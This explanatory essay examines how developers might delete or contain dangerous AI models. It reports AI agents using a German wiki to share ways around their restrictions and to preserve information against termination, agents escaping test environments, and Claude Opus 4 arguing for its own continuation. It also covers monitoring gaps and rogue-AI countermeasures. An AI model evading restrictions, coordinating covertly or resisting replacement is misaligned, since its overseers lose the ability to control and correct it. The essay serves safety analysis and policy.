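Even after a perfect deletion, the laboratory still has the training data, code and settings. Repeating the training wouldn't produce exactly the same weights, because training involves random choices. It would probably produce a model with similar abilities, and if the training method caused the dangerous behaviour, that might return too. OpenAI abandoned a training run from September 2026 and planned extra alignment work for its replacement, so that plan matters more than whether it erased the old weights. Deletion still delays a similar model, because retraining a leading model is expensive and takes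 months. The laboratory could also destroy the data, code and settings, but it would lose its best record of what went wrong.

None of this works once a developer has published the weights. The developer can take down the download page and change the licence, but it can't delete or shut off copies on other people's computers, which run without contacting it. Suppose 500 people have downloaded the weights and each is independently 99% likely to delete them on request. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, and anyone who keeps a copy can make more. Theft causes the same problem, except that the developer may not know whom to ask. A company that keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own servers can still withdraw it.

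### Text, code, data and beliefs

Dealing with what a deleted model leaves behind has no obvious end. A program the model wrote keeps running, and other programs may have come to depend on it. If the model sorted a chemistry laboratory's old trial results into useful and useless, later chemists will rely on its choices without knowing that a model made them. The staff could limit these problems by labelling everything the model writes, so that they can find it later and check it or throw it away.

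Testers can't easily label which of their own beliefs came from the model. A chemist who has read 50 of its designs may become convinced that one family of compounds is promising, and may spend years on it. That is fine if the model was right and honest. If it wasn't, the chemist will still hold the idea after the model is deleted. The testers will also use their impressions of the model when they build the next one. Bostrom's example of an AI that malfunctions to influence its successor depends on their doing so. One precaution would be to have people who never saw the model's work review the decisions that followed from it.

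In 2026, AI agents left a large body of text in places that their developer hadn't chosen.

### The messages on a German wiki

DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when AI agents began writing on it on 24 May 2026. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and their environment was supposed to let them read websites but not write to them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they had left roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki and about 1,000 on other sites by 22 June, when the editing stopped.

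The agents used the wiki to trade answers, links to sources and ways of getting around their restrictions. When a moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, the agents put up backups. According to eSecurity Planet, some posts were about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a blog post by the small technology company noze, quotes a post that advises other agents to share what they have learned before giving their final answer, because the session will end once they answer. Each agent ran for less than an hour and shared no memory with the others, so the wiki served as a common memory that lasted longer than any one of them.

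OpenAI has confirmed part of this. After Reuters reported the story in September, the company acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident", described it as a case of misalignment and said it had not disclosed it publicly. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the incident. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report.

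The rest comes mainly from a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective, who studied the posts. They linked the agents to OpenAI through several kinds of evidence:

- About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service.
- Related traffic came from a service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages.

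The first two pieces of evidence would be weak without the third and OpenAI's acknowledgement, because anyone can type a name and Microsoft's cloud has many customers. The researchers also infer that OpenAI's staff found the wiki and stopped the agents. Somebody on OpenAI's network first browsed the site on 21 June, and the editing ended the next day. This timing fits the inference but doesn't show who found the wiki or stopped the agents. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

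Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the agents' private reasoning, and the researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or in a test, so the posts about termination don't establish that the agents wanted to survive. The posts preserved answers and advice, which would help another agent with the task but wouldn't keep the first one running. The model also remains after a session ends, and OpenAI could start thousands more agents from the same weights a minute later.

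It is harder to explain why an agent would help others at all, since its notes came too late to improve its own score. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent similarly handed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing power as its own budget ran down, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Redwood Research found that some agents in that case risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the group, so a simple desire for a high individual score doesn't fully explain their behavior either.

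noze suggests that cooperation is a common pattern in the human writing from which models learn, and that agents with the same training tend to make the same move when they face the same problem. It compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an obvious place where two strangers who can't talk to each other will both go to meet. This would explain how agents with no shared memory ended up on one forgotten wiki. It doesn't rule out a wish to survive, but it accounts for the posts without one. Better evidence for such a wish would be an agent that gave up points on its task to keep itself running, or one that tried to copy its weights.

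The agents' messages have proved hard to erase. The researchers rebuilt many of the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them, though some could not be recovered. Volunteers then searched elsewhere, and by 10 September they said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were only a few posts, little of the activity had been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites had no known link to a particular company.

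The agents left one trace on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, making almost 30 edits between May and July. Another trace was in Vanderbilt University's public web statistics, which had recorded the agents' database queries and somebody's access key, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

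If OpenAI had deleted the model behind the agents on 22 June, all of these messages would still have been online. A later agent with web access could read them, and so could a later model trained on those pages. Developers can exclude the pages they know about from training data, but volunteers were still finding more months later.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

After deleting a model, a laboratory might remove anything suspicious from the model's work and use the rest to train a successor. Research on what Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025 suggests that this filtering might not be enough.

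Their experiments, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes them, used two language models:

1. The researchers instructed the first model, the teacher, to display some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. They had the teacher produce something unrelated, such as continuations of a series of numbers. Nothing it produced mentioned the trait.
3. They gave the second model, the student, further training on this output alone.
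4. They tested the student for the trait.

The student sometimes acquired the preference, naming the cat as its favourite animal and also answering like a cat lover, with phrases such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5, a smaller model whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma 3.

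The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount, d, which gives the teacher its trait. On any piece of data, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's changes the student's weights by s × J<sup>T</sup>Jd, where s is a small positive number and J<sup>T</sup> is J with its rows and columns swapped.

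Multiplying this change by d shows how far it moves the student in the direction of d. The result is s × |Jd|², which can't be negative because s is positive and |Jd|² is a square. A small step of training on the teacher's output therefore either moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves its position along d unchanged, whether the data is lists of numbers, essays about cats or anything else. If the two models started from very different weights, d would be large, the approximation would fail and the student could match the teacher's numbers without moving towards its other behaviours.

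The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, and it fits the experiment only loosely. The cat-loving teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a small change in its weights, though the two influence its output in somewhat similar ways. Later researchers disagree about how general the effect is. LoRA, the method in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trains a model further by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones alone. If the title is right, a developer that adjusts all the weights may have much less to worry about. But the paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't reveal the details of its training service, so it is harder to say what caused the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

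A love of cats is harmless, but the drug laboratory would worry about a tendency to hide flaws. Suppose it deletes its model but keeps 10,000 designs that its chemists have checked and found sound. If it then trains a successor on those designs, starting from the same pre-trained model, the successor might pick up some of the old model's tendencies along with its knowledge of chemistry. Checking each design more carefully wouldn't help, because the designs might contain nothing wrong. To reduce this risk, the laboratory could start from a different pre-trained model, or let people use the designs but keep them out of training.

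### Why developers keep old models

Companies that retire a model usually stop offering it but don't necessarily erase it. On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

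Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models by comparing them with new ones. Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left no ethical option, it acted in ways Anthropic considered misaligned.

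A promise to keep the weights might make retirement less threatening to such a model and give it less reason to resist. This would work only if the model believed the promise and cared about the difference between storage and deletion. A model in storage isn't running, and storage wouldn't satisfy a model that wanted to keep its successor's values from replacing its own. Anthropic also trains its models to respond to these situations more calmly, which doesn't depend on any promise.

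The incidents of 2026 give stronger support to the research reason. Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5's attacks partly by rerunning the model, which it couldn't have done if it had deleted it. Destroying a dangerous model immediately removes one risk, but makes it harder for the laboratory to avoid building the same thing again.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic provided versions of both.

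Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also gave the model a newsletter after it expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Staff read each essay before posting it, and said they would rarely veto one. Anthropic doesn't promise to do the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Model deprecations*, the company says it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

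This policy conflicts only partly with the proposal to destroy dangerous AIs. It doesn't cover a model that fails its tests before anyone has released it or put it to significant use, as in the drug laboratory example. But it makes no exception for a released model that later proves dangerous. Anthropic would have to keep that model's weights and protect them, since anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. A developer could reduce the risk by storing the weights encrypted on a disconnected machine and dividing the key among several people. Together, they could restore the model for research, or destroy the key if they decided the model was no longer worth keeping.

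### An AI that has already spread

All of this assumes the developer knows where the copies are. If an AI had copied itself to computers around the world, nobody could delete it by going through a list of known copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) examines what the United States could do on its own and at short notice if such an AI threatened the government's survival or human life on a large scale. It covers only three options that might work worldwide and leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

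The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. The strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the strength of the field to about a tenth, and data centres may be well shielded. The attack might damage the power grid more than the AI, leaving people without the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might think that the United States was attacking them and fire back.

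Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but banks, traffic systems, emergency services and armed forces depend on it. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting the physical links. The internet has no central switch, and its many alternative routes keep it working when parts fail. There are more than 1,000 major connection points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. A capable AI might find its own routes or use numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from each computer, and organise that work without the internet.

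The third option is to fight the AI with other software. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and erase them. This option would do the least damage to everything else, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. The hunter would have to be powerful enough to beat the rogue AI while people kept control of it, and he suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. A built-in off switch would help people control the hunter but would also give the rogue AI something to attack. However, the hunter's makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power.

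A government would have to know what it was fighting before choosing any of these. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. The wiki case suggests this could be hard. Although many of those agents put OpenAI's name in their usernames, outsiders couldn't trace most of the newly found sites to any company.

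Vermeer's study considers only what one country could do quickly, which excludes some better responses. Governments and companies that had agreed on a plan beforehand could act together on particular networks and data centres, with much less damage than a worldwide shutdown. He recommends making such plans but puts more emphasis on preventing a crisis, because none of the three options is a dependable substitute for deleting the AI while its developers still have the only copies.

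## Containment measures that developers and governments have adopted or proposed

Nobody has a dependable way to remove an AI that has spread, so most measures developers adopted in 2026 are meant to keep models off outside computers. Each measure blocks only some channels, and most slow research.

### Isolation that survives one failure

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set stricter rules for the environments where it trains and tests models. Any program that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox. Software that only processes a model's output needs one too, because hostile output might compromise it.

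OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that a single failure, in a task or a service that supports it, should not give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. Separate barriers can still fail together if they share a weakness. OpenAI tried to reduce this risk by removing vulnerable services that many tasks shared and by cutting back the permissions that programs held all the time. The agents in the July attack had used a shared internal service as their message board.

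OpenAI wrote that meeting these standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its staff had to examine each kind of work separately before deciding whether it could resume. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first, and in August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move.

The strictest rules apply to Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to all other cybersecurity work. Limiting them this way saves money, but it depends on OpenAI recognising a dangerous model early in its development. It also assumes that less capable models need less containment, although ROME, a small model, mined cryptocurrency during its training.

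### Monitoring and its cost

The August rules also expanded OpenAI's monitoring. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

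Running a simple check on everything and fully investigating only what it flags takes much less work than investigating everything. Suppose a full investigation takes 100 times as much work as a simple check, and the checks flag one item in 1,000. The investigations then add only a tenth to the work of checking. But investigators never see what the checks miss. If the checks catch 90% of dangerous actions and the investigators recognise 99% of those, the system catches about 89%, and perfect investigators would raise this only to 90%.

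OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers, not 20% of all the company's computing. Inference means running a model, as distinct from adjusting its weights. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls the added computing a "substantial compute tax". If a training run spent half its computing on inference, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI says the share varies a lot from one kind of work to another.

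Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, so some runs that used tools went unmonitored. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. By November it was tracking everything its most advanced research models did, with a system that would automatically pause the work if a model got online, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

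Monitoring of this kind is useful against agents that break into other computers. It would help little in the drug laboratory, because a harmful molecule in an answer the chemists requested doesn't look like unauthorised access or data theft.

### A stored copy of the web

In October 2026, OpenAI replaced the live internet with a stored copy in all training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). The models can still search and read pages, which many agents need to do, but they can't reach anyone through those pages. An agent that fills in a form on a stored page doesn't submit anything to a real agency, and it can't leave notes on a wiki for other agents to find.

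The copy still lets information in, which may include messages that earlier agents left on public websites, unless OpenAI has found and removed those pages. An agent trained on the copy also gets no practice with shops that change their prices or websites that reject badly completed forms, so it may be worse at the work customers want. An agent might also notice that the news has stopped and conclude that it is in a test, which would make its good behaviour harder to interpret.

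OpenAI says it can't yet isolate the models completely, because tests need some outside links to run and let people watch them. Critics of boxing can reasonably cite this in support of their argument, since a test that nobody can observe is useless. However, a connection that carries only logs to a monitoring computer gives an agent far fewer ways to affect other people than a web browser does, although engineers still have to make sure that it carries nothing else.

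Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, when it ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat of cases in which Claude submitted real forms during a test. The change doesn't cover the work that Anthropic's own staff do with Claude, which led to some of the unintended actions in the company's October review. It also wouldn't have prevented the break-ins during tests run by Irregular, an outside company, because it applies only to internal evaluations.

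OpenAI's restriction ends when a model leaves research. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. According to EconoTimes, after the first review employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems. A model that hid its aims well enough to pass that review would therefore get online with OpenAI's permission, limited only by monitoring and its remaining safeguards.

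OpenAI intends to keep model training offline until it has better safeguards. It attributes this rule to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could lift the rule once it judged that these had improved.

### Attacking the barriers with the developer's own models

OpenAI tested its new barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which was unreleased at the time. The models tried to reach the internet, cross the security boundaries between internal systems and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. They found flaws but no easy way to escape undetected. OpenAI added monitoring and sent fixes to several open-source projects.

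The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. A single model writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 60 years to produce 200 billion. No human security team could try as many approaches. The repairs went to open-source projects, so other developers that use the same software also benefit.

It is hard to know how many flaws such a search has missed. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A developer could do something similar with two teams of testers. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five undiscovered.

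The estimate is likely to be too low if both teams consist of copies of the same model. They will tend to look in the same places and miss the same flaws, so their lists will overlap even if many flaws lie elsewhere. Including people with different experience would make the estimate more reliable. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would help its staff test its defences, though they would also use OpenAI's models.

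The more serious objection is that no one has tested the barriers against a far more capable AI. OpenAI largely accepts this, as it expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about. EconoTimes notes that the company didn't claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. OpenAI plans to keep testing as its models improve. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so its defences should improve along with the models they contain.

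Using AI models to test the barriers that will contain their successors could work well if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last one that tested them. It works less well after a sudden jump in ability, because the new model's first serious attempt to escape might also be the first test of the barriers against a model that capable. The developer also has to trust the models doing the testing. A misaligned model that found a way out might not report it, and a successor with the same aims might rediscover it. Staff could plant flaws and check that the model reports them, but a clever model might report only the flaws that looked planted.

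### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also restrict how fast data leaves its computers. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 security standard. The standard mainly addresses people stealing model weights, but the same limits would slow a model that tried to copy itself out. They rely on a leading model's weights being much larger than most of what the company needs to send out.

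Suppose a laboratory limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit, or a million bits, a second. A model whose weights fill one terabyte has 8 trillion bits to send, which takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The same connection can carry other things much faster:

| Data leaving the laboratory | Size | Time at one megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| A molecule described in 100 characters | 100 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
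| A message of 3,000 characters | 3 kilobytes | 0.024 seconds |
| 1,000 examples of a model's work, 10,000 characters each | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds |
| The weights of a model the size of ROME | 60 gigabytes | 5.6 days |
| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 93 days |

The limit gives staff three months to notice that somebody is copying the large model. If a thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, staff would still have about 23 days. But the limit hardly delays a threat, a false report or a harmful design. It therefore helps ensure that the laboratory can delete its model later, but does not prevent the model from influencing people first.

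Limiting the rate of outgoing data is mainly a problem for companies with many customers. One megabit a second is enough to send text to fewer than 300 people at once, if each receives 100 tokens a second. Serving 300,000 people at once takes about a gigabit a second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in a little over two hours. A developer can set a much stricter limit on a model in testing, because only a few people need to read its output.

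Size limits also do little against distillation, because 1,000 examples can be enough to train a student model and would take only 80 seconds to send. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly tightened its security out of concern that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models in this way. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* lists fingerprint scans, offline servers and a ban on internet use without approval. Such measures protect the company's files and make it harder for a contained model to reach the outside, but they can't stop customers from collecting the answers the company sells them.

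### Cutting the cables or flooding the building

*Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) summarises a more drastic proposal called Guillotine, which adds physical means of stopping an AI in case every software barrier fails. A hypervisor is a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines and controls what each can reach. Guillotine's designers worry that an AI might study the hypervisor or the hardware and later use what it learned to take control. They therefore want engineers to design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, storage and network equipment, so that the hardware gives the AI less to exploit.

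If those protections fail, machinery could disconnect the network cables. As a last resort, the operators could flood the data centre to destroy the AI. The designers compare these measures to the fail-safes in nuclear power plants and aircraft.

A laboratory can easily reconnect a cable, so it can let an alarm disconnect it automatically and accept some mistakes. But flooding a data centre would destroy it. If the data centre cost $10 billion and the flooding system had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of going off by mistake, the average loss would be $10 million a year. Operators would probably want several people to approve the flooding, which would slow it down and give the AI more time. They might also hesitate if they weren't sure that the AI was dangerous.

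Flooding would stop every program in the building, but it wouldn't affect a copy elsewhere. It also wouldn't reliably erase the weights, because specialists can often recover data from wet disks. Encrypting the weights and destroying the key would be cheaper and more thorough. Physical destruction makes more sense when the AI has taken control of the computers and the operators can no longer rely on their commands to work.

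Readers of Schneier's blog raised other objections. Clive Robinson expected Guillotine to help only briefly, since its designers can't defend against undiscovered kinds of attack. An anonymous reader pointed out that people can't yet secure computers against human hackers, and thought a truly dangerous AI belonged behind an air gap and a Faraday shield. A more favourable reader compared the design to a blow-out preventer, a device that seals an oil well when the pressure gets out of control. But oil companies know roughly how much pressure a well can produce, and nobody has a similar figure for a future AI.

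Jesse Thompson predicted that people would be lazy enough to let the AI manage its own containment. OpenAI plans to have models do most of its security work, which is slightly different because one model can guard another. But if both models have the same training, an argument or trick that works on one may work on the other.

### Making developers justify each run

A developer cannot determine from any of these measures whether it has done enough to let training continue. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed documented safety arguments to fill this gap. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity carries an acceptable risk. Operators in other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

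In its safety case, the drug laboratory might claim that running its model for a week won't harm anyone outside the building. To support this, the staff would have to show that the computer has no network connection, that nobody will make a molecule before an independent chemist reviews it, and that the laboratory can find and erase every copy of the model. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an inspection that confirms there is no cable wouldn't show that the chemist would recognise a hidden flaw. Writing the case would show the staff, before they start, which part of their plan is weakest.

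A safety case doesn't block any channel, so its value depends on someone being willing to reject it. At present, the company that wants to continue the run would also judge the case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in new ways at each level of ability. Evidence from last year's AI may no longer apply, so developers may lack the decades of relevant experience that aircraft engineers can use. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour, and the company is still developing a formal framework.

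### What the law requires of internal testing

AI companies began voluntarily publishing safety policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. A company that breaks a voluntary policy may damage its reputation, but it can rewrite the policy.

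California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed reports that it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and that the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must address risks from using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades human oversight, and explain how the company protects unreleased weights. The developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

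SB 53 lets each company choose its own measures, and the state can then hold the company to them. It doesn't require a sandbox, an air gap or a stored copy of the web. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, mostly covering events that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, wouldn't obviously qualify.

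The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer powerful general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can sign its code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for them to assess several serious risks, including loss of control, and to protect their models' weights. The act mainly covers models that reach the market, so it is less clear how much it requires of a company that tests a model and deletes it without offering it to anyone.

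OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets these laws. Its risk procedures apply to OpenAI's released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI (2026) says some of its other internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Those practices may be more important for containment, but OpenAI could presumably relax them without breaking either law.

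The US Congress has not required containment. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that in August 2026, members were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after a series of security incidents. A law requiring a tested shutdown system would help with runaway agents, but it would help less with a model whose developer saw no reason to shut it down.

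OpenAI agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough and says it wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on what models can do. It says it will support state laws in the meantime, and it backs two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Binding rules would also benefit a company that has already paid for expensive safeguards, because its competitors would have to pay for them too. Legislators should therefore check whether a company is supporting requirements stricter than its current practice, though its commercial interest isn't a reason to reject binding rules.

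A court may impose some requirements before Congress does. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped testing environments, and is seeking an order requiring safeguards. Such an order would bind only OpenAI and would come after the incidents.

### What outside evaluators can see

SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to enter a laboratory. The European code calls for its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. Access still depends heavily on agreements with the developer. OpenAI says outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. Anthropic has allowed the UK AI Security Institute to test some of its models before release, but not others.

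An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can learn what it can do, but not whether its developer's network is secure. To judge that, the evaluator needs to inspect the network, read the logs and talk to the staff. METR's access to transcripts let it work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, but only after the attack was over. An evaluator meant to prevent incidents would need similar access during training, and the freedom to publish findings that the developer dislikes.

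More access can also create more ways out, as the attacks on outsiders during Irregular's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed. Meta reported that a model it was developing also hacked another organisation's system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. SecurityWeek linked that case to Irregular as well.

A developer that keeps its own training offline has to require equally strong containment from everyone who tests its models. It can bring evaluators into its own secure environment instead of giving them a copy of the model or a connection to it. This leaves fewer places for a model to get out, but the developer controls the machines and logs that the evaluators depend on. The evaluators would need a way to check that the logs are complete, such as a separate record that the developer can't edit.
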